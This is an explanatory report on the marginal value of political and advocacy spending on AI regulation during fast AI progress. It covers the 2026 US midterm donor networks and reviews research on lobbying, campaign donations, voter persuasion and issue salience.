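# The value of political and advocacy spending during fast AI progress

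## What is political and advocacy spending, and why might the speed of AI progress change its value?

Political spending is money that people, companies and organisations put into lobbying, elections or public campaigns to change what governments do. Since late 2024, a growing share of this spending in the United States has concerned which rules AI developers must follow, who writes them, and whether individual states may write their own. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the November 2026 congressional midterms. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants far tighter limits on such money, treats the sum as a danger to democracy. People who worry about advanced AI itself also want to know what their own money could do in response,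 and the answer may depend on how quickly the technology advances.

### The kinds of spending

Lobbying is the paid effort to persuade legislators or officials directly about a law, rule or decision. A company might pay people to meet with the committee considering a bill and argue against it. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to a count by the reform group Issue One cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. That total covers everything the four companies lobby about, so they spent less than that on AI rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times what it spent a year earlier.

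Hard money is a donation made directly to a candidate's campaign. Federal law caps it at $3,500 per donor per election, or $7,000 for a candidate who runs in both a primary (the vote that picks a party's candidate) and the general election. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that federal filings showed 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth over $880,000, by the end of March 2026. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. About $186,000 went to Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. Hard money is attractive because the campaign controls it and can spend it on staff, rallies or whatever message it thinks is working.

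An independent expenditure is money spent, without coordinating with any candidate or party, on a message that "expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate" (*Understanding independent expenditures*, by the Federal Election Commission, or FEC, the US elections regulator). There is no limit on the amount. Much of this money passes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In the Bores race, one committee spent $450,000 to help Bores after a rival super PAC had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Raising that $450,000 as hard money for the primary would have taken 129 people, each giving the maximum. The drawback of avoiding the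 cap is that the candidate has no say over the message, so a clumsy ad from an outside group can hurt the person it was meant to help.

Issue advertising argues for or against a policy, or warns about a problem, without telling anyone how to vote. A public campaign combines it with events, press work and other ways of reaching the public. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given $40 million in total to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards, on condition that none of the money influences the election of any candidate. One stated purpose was to "raise the salience" of the policy debate. Salience is how much voters notice an issue and weigh it when they judge politicians. The condition does not fully separate the gift from election spending, because Public First Action has other donors and is tied to three super PACs. When a restricted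 gift covers its educational work, the group has more unrestricted money left for elections.

Donors can also pay lawyers and researchers to draft a policy proposal, from an outline to finished bill text, which a legislator can then pick up. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, for example, would let governments verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Drafting draws less attention than advertising and may be in short supply. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said in June 2026 that there was interest in Washington in federal AI standards but little energy going into writing them before the midterms.

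### Who gives, and what they want

In this report, an industry donor is a company, executive or investor who spends money on politics to support lighter or uniform AI regulation. The largest group these donors spend through is Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes policies that it believes stifle innovation or help China, and it wants national rules to replace what one of its early advertisements called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. The federal government could do this through preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Meta has its own super PACs, which focus on AI policy in Texas and California.

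AI safety donors spend on politics to get stronger safeguards on advanced AI. Their main network is Public First, which includes Public First Action. That group's priorities include more public visibility into AI companies, no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard, and export controls on AI chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores.

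Where donors earn their money is a poor guide to which side they support. Anthropic competes with OpenAI in selling AI models and is also the best-known corporate safety donor. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), July filings show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. Some OpenAI employees are therefore funding the rival of the network that their company's president funds.

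Some observers doubt that "safety" is the right word for either side's spending. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the industry, told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Campaign Legal Center likewise counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", another company paying to shape the rules that will govern it. The suspicion is reasonable, since a firm can sincerely want a regulation and also profit from it. It fits some donors less well, such as the technology workers behind Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC that campaigns for safety rules and workers' rights. The two labels here refer only to the policies donors want, which is the useful distinction for working out what a dollar buys.

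### What counts as fast

Fast progress here means that AI systems become much more capable within months, and so within a single election or legislative cycle. Members of the US House serve two-year terms, and a bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next. If AI systems change greatly in those two years, voters will have chosen their representatives, and donors their candidates, with older systems in mind.

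Anthropic's two donation statements show how this can look to a donor. The first, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, described a "dizzying, increasing pace", from simple chatbots in 2023 to agents that complete complex tasks. The gift was meant to promote transparency from developers, among other policies. By July the company wrote that transparency alone was insufficient. It cited its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and which it had released only to a limited set of cyber defenders. Anthropic has commercial reasons to describe its products as powerful, but its list of requests had grown within five months, before anyone had voted in the midterms. Amodei has written that even the early actions policymakers are now taking may be "at least a year out of step" with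 the technology.

### What one more dollar is worth

Donors need to know the marginal value of political spending, which is the good one more dollar would do given what people have already spent. It can differ greatly from the average value. The first $100,000 behind an unknown candidate may pay for the staff who make a campaign possible, while another $100,000 on top of the $21.3 million in the Bores race pays for a few more advertisements to voters who have seen dozens. Comparing total spending with total results gives the average effect of past dollars, which is a poor guide to the effect of the next one.

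The marginal value breaks into three factors:

*value of one more dollar = P × Δ × B*

*P* is the probability that a relevant decision is made early enough to affect the systems or events it is about. *Δ* is how much the extra dollar changes the chance of the better decision. *B* is how much better that decision is than the one that would otherwise be made, in whatever unit the donor uses to measure good.

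An example with invented numbers shows how faster AI progress could change every factor in the value of political spending and still leave that value the same. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Congress votes on a testing law before the models it concerns are in wide use. If the vote happens, another $1 million raises the chance that the strong version passes by 0.1 percentage points, and the donor values the strong version at $10 billion more than the weak one. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.001 × $10 billion, or $5 million, which is $5 per dollar spent. Now suppose AI progress speeds up. The chance of a timely vote drops to 20%, heavier spending by opponents halves the effect of the donor's money, and the difference in value between the two versions rises to $50 billion. The expected benefit is then 0.2 × 0.0005 × $50 billion, which is still $5 million. An argument that speed makes political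 money very valuable, or worthless, is therefore incomplete if it considers only one factor.

In practice, a dollar can also affect several decisions, as when a lobbyist's contacts from one bill help with the next. The products for those decisions then have to be added up. *Δ* can be negative if the spending provokes a reaction that leaves the donor's cause worse off.

Faster AI progress could raise or lower *P*. It plausibly makes frightening incidents more frequent, and such an incident may open a policy window, a short period in which a major policy change that was previously blocked can pass. Decisions may also move from Congress to the president, the agencies and the security services, who can act without a bill. On the other hand, a law that takes three years to negotiate may pass after the systems it was written for have been replaced. Federal AI legislation had stalled as of mid-2026,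 and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes in practice.

More factors affect *Δ*. If voters come to care about AI, politicians have a stronger reason to follow public opinion and perhaps less reason to follow donors. That could reduce the effect of the safety donor's spending, or reduce the effect of the industry's spending more, depending on what the public wants. Opponents' budgets matter too. At the end of June 2026, Leading the Future held $31.5 million and Public First's bipartisan super PAC held about $494,000, and an AI boom would enrich the donors to both. When executive branch officials make the decisions, campaign donations to members of Congress may reach the wrong people. AI companies have already adapted to that to some extent. The Campaign Legal Center describes them joining other industries in giving millions to President Trump after the 2024 election, when the inaugural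 committee dropped the usual limits on donations. A crisis might also raise *Δ* for a group that has a proposal ready when officials are looking for one.

AI progress can raise or lower *B*. A rule matters more when the systems it covers are more capable, but it can also become inadequate as they improve. If a disclosure law passes and within a year disclosure is no longer enough, as Anthropic came to argue, the law is worth less than its supporters thought when they paid to promote it.

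### Why donors ask about fast worlds separately

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on making AI go well, separates the probability of each scenario for the arrival of human-level AI from the impact a given strategy would have in that scenario. It calls this impact leverage. The three factors above are a way to work out the leverage of political money, so the question here is what a dollar would buy if AI does move fast. This matters in practice for many safety donors, because someone who holds shares in Anthropic or a chipmaker will be richest if AI has advanced quickly and comparatively poor otherwise. The Campaign Legal Center puts the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. An estimate of what political money buys on average across all possible futures is of little use to these donors,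 because they will have most of their money only in the fast ones.

Some investors choose this position on purpose. Roth Tran (2019) named the strategy mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*: a foundation may do better by holding more stock in firms whose activities it opposes, so that it has more money when those activities grow and the need is greater. This makes its portfolio less diversified, and the hedge helps only if a dollar does more good in the world where the donor has more money. Suppose a donor with $10 million thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A diversified portfolio leaves $10 million either way, while one heavy in AI shares leaves $16 million if progress is fast and $4 million if it is slow, which is the same on average. Count the good that $1 million does in the slow world as one unit. If a dollar does twice as much good in the fast world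 as in the slow one, the AI-heavy portfolio produces 18 units on average and the diversified one 15. If a dollar does half as much good in the fast world, the AI-heavy portfolio produces 6 units and the diversified one 7.5.

A 2026 dispute over when to give depends partly on the same point. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that large donors could see returns of 10 to 100 times their money, and should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems speed up AI research itself. MacAskill expects that AI workers could by then do much of the work charities now struggle to hire people for. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that most future donors already hold AI shares. A donor whose $1 billion could supply half of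 this year's philanthropic funding might wait until it had grown to $10 billion, and find that it was 1% of a $1 trillion pool.

Manifund gives elections as an example of something worth buying now, and the case for waiting is weaker for political spending in some respects. The 2028 election will take place in November 2028 no matter how cheap skilled labour becomes, and a donor whose shares have risen tenfold may still give a candidate only $3,500 per election. Lobbying and independent expenditures have no such cap, so the case for delaying them depends on what the money could still change later.

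## What does money buy in ordinary politics?

Political scientists and economists have spent decades trying to measure *Δ*, the difference that an extra dollar makes to what governments decide. Most of their evidence comes from issues such as sugar subsidies, energy taxes and trade. This evidence is the baseline for any argument that fast AI progress makes political money more or less effective.

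### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million at the time, while hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending and regulatory costs were at stake. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) showed that the gap remained a generation later. Candidates, parties and organisations raised $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, and the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from defence contractors. By one estimate, about $192,000 in donations from the sugar industry turned what would have been a 203–210 defeat in the House into a 267–146 victory in 1985, saving a subsidy worth more than $5 billion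 over five years.

A return like that should have led every company with something to gain from the federal government to donate, but 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects voluntary donations from a company's managers or a union's members and passes them on to candidates. Legal limits were not holding back the companies that did give, since only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates came close to the $10,000 maximum, and the average was $1,700.

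Ansolabehere and colleagues think most political giving is a form of consumption, more like a gift to public radio than an investment. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, and the average donor gave $115, far too little to buy a favour. Presidential campaign spending has also stayed at roughly the same small share of national income since 1912, although government has grown enormously. A rival explanation is that politicians sell favours cheaply because they compete for money that only a few donors can provide, but nothing stops other donors from joining in and bidding up the price.

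Companies may also give little because donations get them little. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC donations change how members of Congress vote. In three out of four tests, the donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes away from what donors wanted. They also analyzed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In the simplest version of the analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing the member with someone from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

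These figures predate super PACs. PACs put about $20 million into independent expenditures in the 2000 election cycle. In 2026, two AI networks spent more than that on Alex Bores's primary alone, though inflation accounts for some of the difference. The consumption theory fits a schoolteacher who gives $115 better than it fits a venture capital firm that gives tens of millions. The voting studies also miss most proposals, which die before anyone votes on them.

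### Lobbying and the advantage of the status quo

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided that blind spot in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They picked lobbying organisations from federal disclosure reports, favouring the most active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each what issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade relations with China to the rates paid to social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for about four years.

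Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Where policy had changed by then, the change was usually significant (27 issues) rather than modest (13). Money barely predicted which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%.

Lobbying money may have an effect even though studies struggle to find a link between a group's wealth and its success. A big push for change tends to provoke an equally big push against it, so the two sides had roughly equal resources on most issues. Rich and poor groups were also often on the same side, where they won or lost together. For example, telephone companies fighting a tax on phone calls recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations.

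One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 issues. When the richer side was defending existing policy, it won six times out of seven. When the richer side wanted change, some change followed in five cases out of twelve. A statistical model of all the issues gives similar results. As defenders' resources relative to their opponents' rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile, their chance of preserving the status quo for two years rose from 76% to 94%. For challengers, the same increase raised the chance of getting at least some change from 17% to 32%. The gains from money were therefore similar, at 18 and 15 percentage points, and the defenders' main advantage was that they started from 76%. After four years, the challengers' resources made no detectable difference.

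The American system gives defenders this head start because a bill must pass every stage, from the committee to the president's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of them. Opponents can also easily argue that the effects of any change are uncertain. The White House mattered more than money did. When the administration pushed for change, the estimated chance that existing policy would survive two years fell from 88% to 29%.

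The random sample makes these findings representative of what lobbyists work on, but it doesn't show whether money caused the outcomes. Groups spend on fights they think are close, and spend more when they are at risk of losing, which would hide some of the money's effect. Existing policy may also result from lobbying in earlier decades. The interviews are about 25 years old, but Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have revisited the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, asking whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizens' groups.

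### How a tiny shift in the odds can pay

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), the economist Karam Kang estimates how much lobbying changes a policy's chance of enactment. Kang tracked 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007–2008, following each provision from bill to bill because a tax credit, for example, can fail in one bill and pass in the next. Congress enacted 45 of the 538. Energy companies and trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years, and Kang estimates that all the lobbying over a policy changed its chance of enactment by an average of 0.05 percentage points. Even so, the four main energy coalitions earned estimated average returns of 137% to 152% on their lobbying.

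Both results can be true because the policies were worth so much. Kang puts the average value of a policy to the coal coalition at $802 million, and the coalition spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied over. The spending breaks even if it shifts the odds by just 0.036 percentage points, because 0.036% of $802 million is about $290,000. A shift of 0.09 points would be worth about $722,000, a profit of nearly 150%. With a shift that small, a coalition that lobbied over a hundred such policies would probably see no difference in how many passed.

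The model also gives separate estimates for supporting and opposing a policy. The figures below are for a coalition that lobbies alone, under the conditions where its money has the most effect.

| Lobbying spending | Increase in the chance of enactment if the coalition supports the policy | Decrease if it opposes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |
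| $66,000 | 0.017 percentage points | 0.40 percentage points |
| $3 million | 0.050 percentage points | 1.19 percentage points |

Opposition is more than 20 times as effective as support at every level. A study of the 2009 American climate bill offers some independent evidence for such a gap. It found that lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. The exact ratio is less certain, because the margin of error for the effect of $3 million of opposition includes zero, and Kang notes that the asymmetry may disappear if the model uses a different formula to link spending to the odds.

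Diminishing returns matter at least as much to a donor. Increasing spending 45-fold, from $66,000 to $3 million, only triples the effect. A donor who hopes $1 million will raise a law's chances of passing by 0.1 percentage points is expecting twice the effect that the model predicts for $3 million.

The high average return is also weak evidence about the return on an additional dollar. Companies disclose their total lobbying bill but not what they spent on each policy, so Kang infers the split by assuming that each coalition spends until one more dollar would bring back exactly one dollar. In the model, the last dollar therefore only breaks even, and the profit comes from the earlier ones. An oil company is probably close to that point, but a safety donor with a small budget and a cause worth billions could be far short of it.

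Kang's estimates cover only what happens after someone introduces a proposal in Congress. They leave out lobbying that gets a proposal written or keeps one from being introduced, and either could be worth more than anything in the table.

### What donations get

Donations have a much clearer effect on who gets a meeting than on who wins a vote. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the first randomised field experiment on the question. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the prospective attendees had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "local campaign donors", and the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise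 identical.

Offices agreed to some kind of meeting at similar rates, 48.4% when they heard about donors and 43.3% when they did not. But the member of Congress or the chief of staff (the most senior aide) met the supposed donors in 12.5% of cases (8 of 64 offices) and the supposed constituents in only 2.4% (3 of 127). With so few cases, the true ratio could be well above or below five to one, but a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

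The wording was assigned at random, so it must have caused the difference. Almost no other study of donations can establish cause. The emails did not name the donors or say whom they had given to, so someone who hands over a large cheque in person presumably does better. However, all the offices belonged to one party, and the experiment tested the effect of being known as a donor, which differs slightly from the effect of donating. It also provides very little evidence about policy. Only nine of the legislators signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion from each group, and some of the offices that later signed on had never answered the emails.

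Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used share prices to test whether companies get anything of value from this access. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they describe data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades. They focused on nearly tied races in which a listed company had given to only one candidate. Luck largely decides such races, so companies whose candidate barely won should be much like companies whose candidate barely lost. If politicians reward their donors, the first group's shares should rise compared with the second's. They did not, either overall or in separate checks on Senate races, governors' races, larger firms, or elections after the Supreme Court loosened the rules on corporate election spending in 2010.

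The result rules out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value. This is a tight limit for most purposes, but 0.3% of a company worth $1 trillion is $3 billion, so a very large AI developer could profit substantially from an effect too small for this method to detect. By contrast, *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) studied only close special elections, which fill a seat between regular elections, and found that companies backing the winner outperformed companies backing the loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their equity value. The null result is the safer guide to the average donation because it covers a far broader set of races.

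The meetings experiment suggests why the share-price study might miss some of the value of access. CREDO's members got better access from legislators they may never have given to. If known donors get better access in every office, a company has the same access whether its candidate wins or loses, and comparing winners with losers would not show what that access is worth. Access may also be worth less than people assume, since it may amount to only half an hour with a chief of staff.

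Investors seem to value lobbying. When Congress tightened the rules on lobbyists in 2007, shares in companies that lobbied fell 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. But *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reports that major campaign finance rulings had no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies involved, although the rulings affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate donations.

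### Persuading voters

Unlike paying to influence current officeholders, paying to change who holds office depends on voters, who are very hard to persuade in a typical November election. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, in which canvassers from the group Working America talked to voters at their doors. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They have less evidence on television and online ads, but guess that the effect is also zero.

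They offer two reasons. First, most voters choose by party, which the ballot shows. Second, by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard as much of the campaigns' messages as they care to remember. Contact many months before the vote does change minds, but the effect fades before election day.

The experiments found that campaigns do persuade people in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and on ballot measures, where voters decide directly on a law and usually see no party label. Campaigns sometimes got results in general elections too, but these were exceptions in which the opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find the voters who would mind. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in a summary of the research that early experiments in one state helped Working America choose whom to visit, which brought in 5.6 more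 votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting would have.

These experiments randomise individual voters, so an opponent cannot cancel out the effect by responding only to the people who got the message. A finding of zero therefore means the contact itself did nothing. The experiments do not test whether a candidate would win votes by changing position, or whether money is better spent on getting supporters to the polls.

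The evidence on television advertising is better and a little more encouraging for donors. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied races from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. Campaigns advertise where they expect to do well, so a simple comparison of advertising and results would be misleading. One of their solutions, which they explained in Newsday, was to compare neighbouring counties on either side of a boundary between television markets. Such counties are alike in most ways but see different numbers of ads. This method is less reliable than an experiment because the counties may differ in unmeasured ways, but it measures the effect of real advertising on real results.

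They found that ads affect the vote at every level, but much more in lesser-known races than in presidential ones. An earlier version of the work estimated that a campaign gains about 0.2 percentage points of the vote for every 1,000 ads it runs beyond its opponent's total, according to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects "are small and go away quickly", though they can still decide a close race. The ads worked mainly by changing what people thought of the candidates, and did less to get them to vote.

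The difference between offices makes sense if advertising works by telling people things they don't know. By October, nearly everyone has an opinion of a presidential candidate, but few people have one of a candidate for state treasurer or of the eight people running in a congressional primary, so the first ads that introduce a candidate can have a large effect. The AI networks' primary spending in 2026 therefore went into the kind of election where ads are most persuasive, at least until voters know the candidates.

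Winning a seat can be worth more than influencing its holder. In the Chamber of Commerce analysis, a change of party moved a member's voting record at least 15 times as much as an extra $60,000 in donations. The choice in a primary is narrower because the candidates belong to the same party and would vote alike on most issues. AI may be an exception because it is a new issue on which candidates of the same party can disagree sharply.

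### Who is defending the status quo on AI?

In ordinary politics, money reliably gets donors a hearing from senior people, makes unknown candidates known, and helps protect existing rules. It rarely changes how legislators or committed partisans vote, and it rarely gets a new law passed without help from inside the government.

Whether this favours industry donors or safety donors depends on the bill. When industry donors ask Congress to override state AI laws, they need a majority at every stage, and safety donors can win by blocking the bill at any one of them. When safety donors ask for a federal testing law, the positions are reversed, and 58 of the 98 issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample suggest that such efforts usually fail. The same $1 million could therefore have different effects in the two fights.

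Fast AI progress complicates this for safety donors. Defending a state law that requires safety reports is relatively cheap, but replacing it with a stronger one when it is no longer adequate requires lobbying for change, which is slow. By the end of the study, 62 of the 98 issues had been lobbied on for at least six years.

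## Does money lose influence when the public is paying attention?

Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues, including what social workers in nursing homes should earn. Few voters have a view on that, so a member of Congress can side with donors at almost no risk. Siding with donors is riskier on an issue that voters watch. If fast AI progress makes AI one of those issues, political spending could have less influence, at least for donors whose demands are unpopular.

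A rough formula gives the cost to a legislator:

*votes at risk = N × s × m*

*N* is the number of people who vote in the district. *s* is the salience of the issue, measured here as the share of voters who would let it decide their vote. *m* is the margin of opinion, the share of voters against the donor's position minus the share in favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300,000 people vote, opinion is 80–20 against the donor, and the donor's advertising is worth 1,000 votes. If one voter in a thousand decides on this issue, a politician who sides with the donor loses 180 votes and gains 1,000. If one voter in fifty does, the politician loses 3,600 votes for the same gain. The loss equals the gain when one voter in 180 decides on the issue.

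Most polls measure *m*. Attention works through *s*, which is much harder to measure.

### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on who may buy and control companies. Voters rarely noticed these rules, and managers largely got the ones they wanted. Culpepper calls this quiet politics and attributes the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, rather than to campaign donations. The main finding, stated in the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest. These were a dull technical matter until the energy company Enron collapsed, after which the firms' quiet methods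 stopped working.

Governments defer to business partly because they need its technical expertise and partly because they want companies to do well, as Morgan and Ibsen (2021) explain in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. Both reasons apply strongly to AI. Governments need AI companies' expertise because nobody knows more about an unreleased model than the company that built it.

Donations seem to follow a similar pattern in Congress. *PACs, issue context, and congressional decisionmaking* (Witko, 2006) analysed 20 legislative proposals and found that PACs could influence votes on issues that were neither ideological nor visible. On visible, ideological issues, they were more likely to influence how much members took part in committee work. A donor who cannot change a highly visible vote may therefore still get an ally to work harder on the bill's text. This sample is small, but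 a much larger study had a similar result. According to American Affairs, Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

### What happens when the public looks away

Salient issues differ from obscure ones in many ways besides attention, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of attention. Two teams of economists avoided this problem by using disasters. A tornado's timing is unrelated to the congressional calendar, and while it dominates the news, members keep voting on unrelated bills with less public attention.

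*Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan, 2018) covers 1,525 bills that reached a final House vote between 2005 and October 2017 and on which at least one interest group had taken a side. It compares the dates of those votes with the dates of 200 large, sudden natural disasters in the United States. For each member and bill, it records whether the groups supporting or opposing the bill had given the member more money. For example, Patrick McHenry, a Republican from North Carolina, had received $254,050 from groups that supported a bill to weaken consumer protections in car lending and $1,000 from groups that opposed it, so his yes vote counted as a vote with donors.

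On the day a disaster struck, the evening news on the three main networks cut its political coverage by about 0.6 minutes per half-hour broadcast, and coverage took about three days to recover. The final version of *Under the cover of disaster* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that members of Congress sided with their donors roughly 80% of the time in the three days before a disaster and 86% in the three days from its start. Votes against donors therefore fell by almost a third while the public was distracted, then returned to normal.

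Kaplan and colleagues checked several other explanations. Members from states the disaster missed also changed their votes, so local damage is not the cause. If Congress had added disaster relief to the bills, all members should have become more likely to vote yes, but those whose donors opposed a bill became more likely to vote no. House leaders also did not hold more votes after disasters or pick bills with more interest-group money behind them.

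Balles, Matter and Stutzer ran a similar study, *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*. Kaplan and colleagues describe its headline result as virtually the same as their own. The main design difference is that Balles, Matter and Stutzer included man-made events, such as terrorist attacks and mass shootings. This gives them more events, but an interest group may change its own position after such an event, as the gun lobby might after a shooting. Because the two teams used nearly the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets would be.

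The results don't prove that donations caused the votes. Members may have followed their own convictions when the public was paying less attention, and their donors may have shared those convictions. That would be another reason to spend on winning seats. Even under normal scrutiny, members sided with their donors four times in five, so ordinary public attention leaves most of their agreement intact.

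The studies also measure attention to politics in general over a few days, so they don't show how legislators behave when one issue stays in the news for a year. But they do suggest a risk during fast AI progress, which may produce a lot of news at once. A cyberattack or a wave of layoffs could push a vote on another AI rule out of the headlines, just as a hurricane would.

### Business can win in public too

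The 2008 financial crisis turned bank regulation from an obscure subject into a very public one, so it is a good test of what happens when attention lasts for years. Gatto, in *Dressed for success*, argues that business groups got their way less often at the start of the crisis, but that this effect later disappeared. The fight over a European tax on financial transactions followed this pattern. The financial industry did badly while public anger set the agenda. As the crisis faded, the industry regained influence by circulating research, recruiting businesses outside finance, and linking its case to wider social goals, all to water down the proposal.

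German banks won concessions while the public was still paying attention. After the financial crisis, the European Union was rewriting its rules on bank capital, the money a bank must raise from its owners or keep from its profits to absorb losses on loans. Keller (2018) found that German lobbyists obtained easier treatment for loans to small and medium-sized businesses through a noisy public campaign. According to Morgan and Ibsen, the banks persuaded other companies and trade unions that strict rules would leave small firms short of credit. The provision was highly technical, but the campaign made it popular by focusing on small firms instead of banks. In the formula's terms, the banks changed the sign of *m* and then raised *s*. The AI industry is attempting the same when it warns that regulation will help China.

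Business has both lost and won Swiss referendums that had the public's full attention. Anger over executive pay grew after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and 67.9% of voters approved limits on it in 2013 despite opposition from business. But voters soundly rejected a higher inheritance tax after business warned that companies would withdraw investment. Similar warnings failed in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, where supporters of leaving dismissed them as "Project Fear".

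These cases also suggest that salience can rise within one congressional term, but that turning it into law can take far longer. In March 2014, only 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, and just over two years later the country voted to leave the EU. The Swiss vote on executive pay came twelve years after Swissair's collapse and seven years after campaigners launched the initiative. An AI rule that took as long would arrive after many generations of models.

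Business is also weaker in public when it is divided. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests and began to fight individually once they saw that the government would impose tough reforms. AI companies started out divided, with Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funding opposing networks, so politicians who want to regulate them can already point to an industry ally.

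### How salient is AI?

Public opinion on AI is lopsided. In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press story on the same poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026), reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties and of independents.

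These views seem to have hardly changed, even as AI models have become much more capable. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, seven months before the Associated Press poll found 64%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose.

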